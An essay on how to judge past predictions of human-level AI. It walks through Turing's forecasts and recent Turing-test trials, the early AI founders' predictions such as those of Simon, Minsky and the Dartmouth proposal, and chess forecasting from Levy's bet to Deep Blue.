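# Predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2019, and what their record shows

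## What a prediction of human-level AI says, and when it counts as wrong

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing predicted a date for something close to it, and computer scientists, engineers and futurists have predicted dates ever since. Others have replied that human-level AI would take centuries or could never happen. Since the 2000s many writers have preferred the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence rather than skill at one task. A timeline prediction gives a date for such a machine, a range of dates, or a probability that it will exist by a certain date.

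Old predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation. Many of their dates have passed, and people who doubt current forecasts that it will arrive soon often cite the old ones. But people who quote a prediction often leave out its conditions, and sometimes the event its author had in mind. It is harder than it looks to decide what would have made a prediction wrong, and we have to do that before we can score it.

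### The field from 1956 to 2012

Artificial intelligence took its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had just written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Over the next decade, other programs played checkers and solved algebra problems, and ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. In the mid-1970s funders lost patience and the first "AI winter" began, a period when funding and confidence fall sharply.

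Businesses became interested in AI again in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules from specialists to one narrow task. Japan's government began a large computing programme in 1982, and Western governments started their own. By the end of the decade the market for expert systems had collapsed, and a second AI winter followed. Researchers turned towards statistics and learning from data. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a driverless car from Stanford finished a desert course in 2005, and IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011, though none of these machines could do what the others did. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers on data, has been the dominant method ever since and produced the large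 language models behind today's chatbots.

### The parts of a prediction

A timeline prediction has an event, a date, some degree of confidence and, often, conditions. Most of the difficulty is in defining the event. "A machine as intelligent as a person" doesn't specify which person, which tasks, or who judges. One person may mean a machine that converses well and another a machine that could do any office job, so their dates may be decades apart even if they agree about how AI will progress.

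Conditions are easier to handle, as long as people quote them along with the forecast. If a forecaster expects human-level AI by 2000 provided that funding continues, and funding collapses, we can't call the forecast wrong because its condition wasn't met. Forecasters usually convey their confidence through their wording. Early ones wrote "I believe" or "certainly" and seldom gave a probability.

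As for the date, small differences of wording change what counts as failure. Take the year 2000.

The prediction "Human-level AI will arrive in 2000" would be wrong if human-level AI arrived in 1990, and just as wrong if it arrived in 2010. Few forecasters meant the exact calendar year, so it is fair to allow some error. How much should depend on the prediction's distance, which is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. An error of five years is a tenth of the distance for a prediction made fifty years ahead, but the whole distance for one made five years ahead.

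A prediction of human-level AI "by 2000" is wrong only if no such machine exists by then. A machine built in 1970 would have made the prediction true, but anyone who had relied on it for planning would have been caught unprepared.

A prediction that human-level AI will not arrive before 2000 is wrong only if it arrives before then. The prediction is correct whether human-level AI arrives in 2001, in 3000 or never, so it is easy to get right. A sceptic who made many correct predictions of this kind may have had no better idea of the real date than the optimists did.

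No single outcome can refute a forecast of "50% by 2000". The usual remedy is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if human-level AI arrives by the stated date and 0.81 if it doesn't. With hundreds of forecasts, we could check whether half of the events given a 50% chance happened, but human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. A single outcome can still shift our trust between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2000 and another gave 10%. The first forecast implied a 10% chance that it would not arrive by then, and the second implied a 90% chance. Since it did not arrive, a reader who trusted both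 forecasters equally beforehand should now favour the second by nine to one, although the first may have been reasonable and unlucky.

### Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

Turing's forecast is the most famous in the field and a good test of these distinctions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This game is the origin of what people now call the Turing test, in which the questioner usually has to tell a machine from a human.

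Later in the paper, Turing forecast that in "about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> to play the game well enough that, after five minutes of questions, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling correctly which player was which. The date is therefore roughly 2000, and the condition is a memory of a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Turing expressed his confidence only as "I believe", without giving a probability. The event is modest, because a questioner who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, and the forecast requires questioners to be wrong only at least three times in ten.

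Turing also gave some of the reasoning behind his forecast. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He inclined to the lower values and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the storage, so he estimated that a machine would need about 10<sup>9</sup> digits. He expected engineering to be adequate and thought machines were already fast enough, so the remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 10<sup>9</sup> digits, enough to fill the store. He hoped for a quicker method and suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He conceded that the only really satisfactory support for the forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

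At the end of the century, machines were still far from meeting Turing's forecast. Fairly unsubtle questioning exposed entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Some programs did better. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and in 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of them. Taken at face value, PC Therapist's result would mean Turing's forecast came true nine years early. But these trials were tiny and, according to the same entry, give no strong grounds for a conclusion about the average questioner.

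The experiment Turing had asked for was run a quarter of a century after the date in his prediction. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026). Each questioner talked to a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Questioners picked GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in February 2025, as the human 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time, well below the 70% maximum in Turing's prediction. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish too, from an experiment for which 66 people registered.

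GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, questioners took it for the human 36% of the time, which fails the 50% standard that Jones and Bergen set. It still meets Turing's forecast that questioners would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right in 64% of those games. The students did better than the online participants and were right in 72%, which is above Turing's limit. That limit is rather undemanding, since questioners identified the human correctly only 77% of the time against ELIZA, a 1966 program with a few simple rules that was included as a control.

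Another model that passed with the persona, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing thought sufficient. If his figure of 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits is part of the forecast, these trials do not satisfy it. It seems more natural to read the figure as a bad supporting estimate. On that reading, the event Turing described did happen, about 75 years after the forecast instead of 50.

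Whether a machine has passed Turing's *test* is a separate question, because the forecast's 70% and five minutes need not be the pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, objected that no reported test had conformed to Turing's terms. She wrote before the GPT-4.5 trials, but part of her objection also applies to them. Turing set no time limit for the test itself. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, argues in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the game between the man and the woman is part of how the test is scored, and that the machine does well enough if questioners misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man.

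Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran the test as Copeland interprets it, with 37 untimed games of each kind. All but one participant identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. It clearly failed, but it is an older model and had instructions to answer in formal language.

Jones and Bergen played no man-and-woman games. The omission hardly matters for GPT-4.5, which would fall short on Copeland's scoring only if men posing as women fooled questioners more than 73% of the time. The five-minute limit is a more serious objection. When Jones and Bergen extended it to fifteen minutes, questioners still chose GPT-5, with the same persona, as the human in 59% of games. This makes it less likely that the shorter limit explains GPT-4.5's result, though questioners still couldn't continue until they were satisfied.

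Turing expected a full success to take much longer. In a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), the mathematician Max Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred". Turing replied that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This is consistent with his 1950 forecast, because that forecast concerns partial success in a short game, while the 1952 one rules out success at a harder test before 2052.

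Turing's 1952 forecast may also have failed already, depending on which test counts. Jones and Bergen barred no questions, and the questioners who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions were the most accurate. If their trials are good enough, a machine passed 27 years earlier than Turing forecast in 1952 and 25 years later than he forecast in 1950. If the test must be untimed, the 1952 forecast still stands. To avoid this ambiguity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wrote down their rules when they bet in 2002 on whether a machine would pass by 2029.

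We can't learn much about human-level AI from any of this. Questioners made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and adds that the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That prediction has failed so far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, told Communications of the ACM that language models arguably pass the Turing test but are still "deeply flawed imitators".

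### AI in December 2026

What the machines can do is a better test, and the evidence from November 2026 is mixed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Understanding AI reported that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

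Three days before that release, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own office. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

People disagree about whether this is human-level AI. Some judge by the hardest intellectual tasks, and will find it odd not to call a system human-level when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Others ask whether a machine could replace a competent colleague in everything the colleague does in a week, and Epoch's results support their doubts. The definition at the start of this section covers the whole range of intellectual work, which favours the second group, but the word "roughly" is loose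 enough to give the first group some support.

The dispute doesn't affect most of the record. No machine in 1978 or 2000 was human-level by any definition, so forecasts that machines would have the full range of human abilities by either date were wrong. The dispute does affect forecasts for the 2020s, and claims that machines would take centuries to reach human level or would never reach it. The fairest way to judge these is by the event the forecaster described, if they described one.

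## The founders' forecasts from their first programs, 1955 to 1970

Turing made his forecast before any AI program had run on a computer. The next forecasters had programs to point to, or expected to have them soon. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy started an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). None of them wrote out the argument behind their forecasts in full, but it goes roughly like this:

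1. Thinking, including what people call intuition, consists of manipulating symbols, with rules of thumb to guide the choice of the next step.
2. Computers can do this too, and programs already solve small problems that people need intelligence to solve.
3. Harder problems need more of the same: more rules, longer programs and faster machines.
4. So machines will soon handle the whole range of problems that people can.

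The researchers had little evidence for the third premise. But the programs were impressive, and seeing how they worked makes the forecasts easier to sympathise with.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist took its theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It tried only known theorems that resembled its target. This method can miss a proof that a program could in principle find by generating every possible one in order of length, but there are far too many to generate. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

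In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, according to his obituary in The New York Times (2001). When Russell heard of it, he wrote back that he wished he and Whitehead had known before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand".

That December, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver, which separated the method of solving a problem from the subject matter. The method compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies a rule that reduces it. Suppose the program has to turn the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into the equivalent "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so the program looks in a table for a rule that changes order, and swaps the two halves. The formula still has "implies" where the goal has "or",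 so the program applies another rule from the table and gets "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q then produces the goal. When a rule doesn't apply yet, the program first works on the smaller problem of reaching a formula to which it does.

This procedure is not specific to logic. With a different table, the same program could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but a person had to write the table.

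Even cautious observers found the early programs promising. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to assist people, and accepted that machines able to think on their own might take a very long time to arrive. But in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems did about as well as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. He thought the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions that confined each program to one area.

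### The Dartmouth proposal

The earliest of these forecasts appears in a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months the next summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They forecast that a carefully selected group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They thought that existing computers might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was their own inability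 to write programs that made full use of those computers.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal "wildly inaccurate", but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The proposers knew as much about computing as anyone. Computers were already doing mathematics that only skilled people could do before, and nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder for a computer.

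"Wildly inaccurate" seems too harsh if we read the forecast literally, since it required an advance on only one problem out of four. The forecast also depended on the group working together for a summer, which never happened. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 requested, that almost everyone came for short periods which didn't all overlap, and that there was "no real joint work". Only the team behind the Logic Theorist and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, brought results from computer programs. Still, Gelernter's geometry program grew out of a suggestion Minsky made at the meeting, and McCarthy took from the Logic Theorist an idea that led to Lisp, for decades the main programming language of AI.

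In 2006 McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He didn't blame the arrangements. So the proposal is better evidence of how easy McCarthy and his co-authors thought the problem was than of a failed forecast.

### Four predictions for 1967

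Simon was much bolder two years later. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, giving an address that Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passages. Simon said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years:

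- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He also said that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This is his only 1957 forecast about human-level AI, and we can't score it because it has no date. People sometimes quote it as if the ten-year deadline applied to it too.

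Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but this did not satisfy the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote to the journal to object. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, summarized his complaint as a charge that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Bellman was right on the first charge. None of the predictions had come true by November 1967, and the chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

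*Theorems.* The Logic Theorist had only proved theorems that were already in a book. A program by William McCune was a stronger candidate. In 1996 it settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, though mathematicians could dispute how important that was. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important, and Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of it in November 2026, but a person had stated it in 1859. If "discover" means the machine must come up with the statement as well as the proof, neither case quite fits Simon's words.

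*Music.* The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that the result was aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, his prediction was nearly true when he made it. But he had predicted that critics, not just one judge, would find considerable value in a computer's music, and nothing a computer had composed by 1967 had won that acceptance. The prediction looks better by the 1990s, when some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's program for real Bach. Even then, it is unclear how much credit belongs to Cope, who chose the method and the examples.

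Simon meant his prediction about psychology literally. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as denying that the comparison of mind and computer was a metaphor, because he regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) tried to provide such a theory in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. By 1967 many psychologists described memory and attention in terms borrowed from computing. If that loose usage counts, Simon foresaw a real change in the field. But it was nowhere near "most theories", and still isn't.

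Simon scored the predictions very differently. In 1994 he told Omni magazine that everything had come true except the chess prediction, which was off by only a factor of four (Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask where he had published the chess prediction, Simon added that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

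It is hard to agree with him, because he gave a date, and anyone who had planned for 1967 based on his forecast would have been badly misled. He could fairly claim to have picked things that computers would eventually do, at a time when many people thought the idea absurd. The email doesn't specify which theorem or music he had in mind.

### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This may be the most quoted early forecast, and people often get its date wrong. American Heritage (2001), for example, placed it around 1967 and gave the deadline as 1985 instead of 1980.

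People also tend to leave out the next sentence. The one they quote begins with "Technologically", and the next begins with "Economically". In it, Simon wrote that men would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough and changeable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser quotes the whole passage and concludes that it isn't so clear that Simon was forecasting human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many areas.

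But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even in work that machines do better. Simon gave an example in another 1960 paper, which Langlois discusses. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm should then use its computers for the arithmetic, and it will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computers are better at both jobs. The omitted passage therefore limits what Simon expected firms to do with machines, but it doesn't narrow his sweeping forecast of what machines would be able to do.

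In the other paper, Simon forecast that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in "any and all human functions in organizations." He thought the eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than the brain, and that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem solving within a decade. So he was forecasting something very close to human-level AI. He was wrong both about the thinking, which he expected by about 1970, and about the full range of human functions, which he expected by about 1980.

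Simon's forecast about jobs did much better. Langlois thinks it held up remarkably well, with people moving into design, management, maintenance and personal service as machines took over routine work. But this only weakly supports Simon's reasoning, since people kept the flexible jobs of 1980 for the simpler reason that no machine could do them.

### Minsky's and McCarthy's forecasts

Minsky was more careful in 1961 than his reputation suggests. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said at 33, adding that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. No machine had done so when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it might happen.

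By 1967 Marvin Minsky was no longer cautious. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, he was predicting this for some time between 1992 and 1997. The forecast clearly failed, because AI was then recovering from its second winter and its most famous machine could only play chess.

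The evidence about McCarthy is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was writing twenty-five years later and describing a goal, and people who found laboratories often aim for more than they expect to achieve. His account fits McCarthy's admission in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than he thought, but it shouldn't go into a list of failed predictions as though McCarthy had written it himself.

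### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would start to educate itself and within months be a genius. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little wishful and commonly said they would need fifteen years.

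Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that describe the denial. Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky objected vehemently as soon as he saw the article and issued a letter denouncing it, and Pamela McCorduck wrote that he produced a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

Other details in the article give reason to doubt Darrach. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when, in Crevier's words, it could "barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach also described watching the robot roll down a hallway, search several offices and push a block off a platform. Bertram Raphael, one of its builders, told McCorduck that the team had been changing computer systems during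 the visit and never demonstrated anything. The team had photographed Shakey doing the block task in October 1969, but by Raphael's account Darrach never saw it. Raphael said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

The quotation could still be accurate. A careless reporter can quote someone correctly, and the people who disputed the article had been embarrassed by it. Minsky's memory of his own views isn't fully reliable either. He said in 1997 that he had shared McCarthy's opinion that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. That range also doesn't fit well with what Minsky wrote in 1967. Minsky's rebuttal might settle the question, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy.

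Still, Minsky promptly denied the "three to eight years" quotation, and a witness says the same article contains invented quotations. These are enough reason to leave it out of any tally of his predictions. His 1967 sentence, which is in his own book, is enough to show overconfidence. Other lines from the article have also changed as people repeated them. Life reported Minsky as saying that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. American Heritage turned this into a 1967 remark that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets".

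### Why more of the same did not work

The founders' argument went wrong in moving from small problems to large ones. A program that looks ahead has to consider about *b<sup>d</sup>* possibilities, where *b* is the number of choices at each step and *d* is the number of steps. In an interview archived by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, an early AI researcher illustrated this with chess, where a player has about thirty possible moves. Looking two moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about a thousand possibilities. Four moves ahead means about a million, and six nearly a billion. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help little, because a machine a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further.

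Rules of thumb help more, since they make *b* smaller. If they can narrow thirty moves to the five most promising, looking six moves ahead means checking about 16,000 possibilities instead of 729 million. Savings like this explain why the first programs seemed so promising. But at twenty moves, even five choices per move lead to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities. Better rules let a program look further ahead before the number of possibilities becomes unmanageable, but each harder problem needs better rules again.

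The founders knew that trying every possible answer was impractical. The Dartmouth proposal called it inefficient, and Simon said that chess takes "tremendous selectivity" to avoid looking at some 10<sup>20</sup> positions (Stewart, 1994, *OMNI INTERVIEW*). But they wrongly expected that researchers would keep finding good enough rules for narrowing the search, and that rules from one kind of problem would carry over to the next.

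Logic and checkers were misleading places to start because their legal moves are few and exact, and a program can check whether it has won. Simon had told his audience in 1957 that most of an executive's decisions are nothing like this, because the goals are vague and the essentials are often expressed in words. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, involves no list of legal moves. Before the General Problem Solver could attempt it, a programmer would have had to write a table of every relevant difference between a bad policy and a good one, along with the rules for removing each, and writing that table would have taken most of the intelligence the task requires. Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, concluded that the techniques of the period were of no use beyond "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas".

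The Dartmouth group also underestimated the hardware they would need. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, points out that anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that later passed a Turing test, takes up nearly 90 million times as much memory as the IBM 701 had. It also learned from text most of what a programmer in 1960 would have tried to write down as rules. Programmers did not build language models by extending the Logic Theorist, though thinking may still be symbol manipulation in some sense.

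Some people saw the difficulty early. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but at a panel discussion in 1961 he said that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components would do together what no single component did alone. This is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run on digital chips. At the same discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had said he was no expert on computers, asked Minsky how long they would have to wait.

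Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question seriously for a week or so in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have believed the forecasts if he had spent only a couple of days on it, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky.

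## Chess as a test of forecasting

Beating the world chess champion was the most clearly defined goal the first AI researchers set themselves. Chess players also have numerical ratings, so people could measure how far the best program was from the champion and how fast it was catching up. This makes chess a good case for comparing forecasting methods.

Researchers often made two separate predictions about chess at once. They gave a date by which a machine would beat the champion, and they expected that such a machine would have to think roughly as people do, so that building it would reveal how intelligence works.

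### Levy's bet

Chess programs could barely play when Simon predicted in November 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives Alex Bernstein's program of that year a beginner's rating, about 800. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program was designed to imitate grandmasters and took more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later built chess machines, laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". In a memoir reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he points out that the program had never played a tournament game and was nowhere near master level. Simon later told him that such predictions were useful because they galvanized the field, but that doesn't show they were likely to come true.

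John McCarthy made a more modest prediction in 1968. At an AI workshop in Edinburgh, he lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no program would win a match against him in that time. Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet*. Three more AI researchers, Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, joined McCarthy's side and more than doubled the stake.

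According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy wrote that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977. In Toronto in 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints a letter in which Levy complained that Kozdrowicki was the only one of his opponents in the bet who hadn't paid. Levy won a second bet in 1984. In 1989, twenty-one years after McCarthy predicted that a program would beat him within ten, he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built.

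Levy's longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In 1973, in a passage reprinted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he was tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He added that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He also bet a Soviet programmer a case of Scotch that a computer could not master the rook-and-pawn against rook ending, and lost within about a year.

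### Extending the line of ratings

Chess uses Elo ratings, which go up when a player scores better than expected and down when the player scores worse. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of the points in their games. A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the starting rating for masters and 2500 for grandmasters. Levy's rating was 2380, between the two.

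*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by Deep Thought's builders, gives a short history of machine ratings. The best program passed 2000 in 1979, Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had reached 2552 by the summer of 1990. Ratings therefore rose 552 points in eleven years, or about 50 a year. The paper lists Kasparov's record rating as about 2900, 348 points above Deep Thought. At 50 points a year, a machine would close that gap in about seven years, in 1997.

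On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor at IBM, beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match.

The projection's accuracy was partly luck. On the international rating scale Kasparov was nearer 2800 in 1990, and using that figure as the target gives a date of 1995. The match was also too short to settle which player was stronger. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, which is what a player with a lead of only 58 points would expect, and six games can't establish a lead that small. AI Impacts notes that the win did not prove Deep Blue had the higher rating, and says a program on ordinary hardware overtook the best human rating in 2006.

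Extrapolating from a shorter record would have given a much worse forecast. Around 1966, MIT's MacHack-6 became the first program to play at the level of an average tournament player, about 1500. A line from the 800 rating of Bernstein's program in 1957 through that point reaches Levy's rating in 1977, a year before the bet ended. McCarthy could have drawn that line and felt confident of winning, although one of its two points is a later estimate with no clear source.

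The trend became easier to trust as it got longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best program rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled only about four years of normal progress, and new hardware seems to explain part of it.

### How the forecasts compare

By the 1980s, Levy no longer thought a computer world champion was science fiction. He published an article called *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). In the same year, he extrapolated from the ratings of programs between 1967 and 1985 and arrived at 1994 as the year a computer would beat the world champion. We know this result from a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), in which a participant summarised a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. The book also gave the guesses of 43 computer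 scientists and strong players at a 1989 tournament. Their median guess was about 2000, and the mean, excluding answers of "never", was 2005. Levy's own guess was 2014, twenty years later than the year he had extrapolated.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had guessed 2000. In the 1993 discussion he moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent a couple of years on a problem he couldn't solve. His program couldn't tell whether a pawn that no enemy pawn could stop and no friendly pawn could protect would win the game or be lost, though Hyatt usually could. He thought deep calculation would get a machine past masters, but not past Kasparov. The weakness was real, but it didn't have to be fixed before a machine could beat Kasparov. Hyatt's knowledge of chess programs made his forecast less accurate, whereas Berliner's knowledge of chess had helped him in 1957.

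Kasparov was too confident as well. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

Hsu and colleagues based their forecast on computing speed. Programmers had found in the 1970s that searching one half-move (a move by one side) further ahead added about 200 points to a program's rating. The team planned a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought, which would let it search nearly four half-moves further. They expected it to reach a rating of 3400 and to beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

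The Deep Thought team overestimated how much extra speed would raise the machine's rating. Robinson (1995) estimated that each doubling of speed added about 40 points above a rating of 2500, roughly half the earlier rate. In 1997 Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, some 270 times as many as Deep Thought. Those eight doublings, at 40 points each, would have raised Deep Thought's rating to about 2870. But the team's estimate had included a 500-point margin, so the five-year error came mostly from how long the machine took to build.

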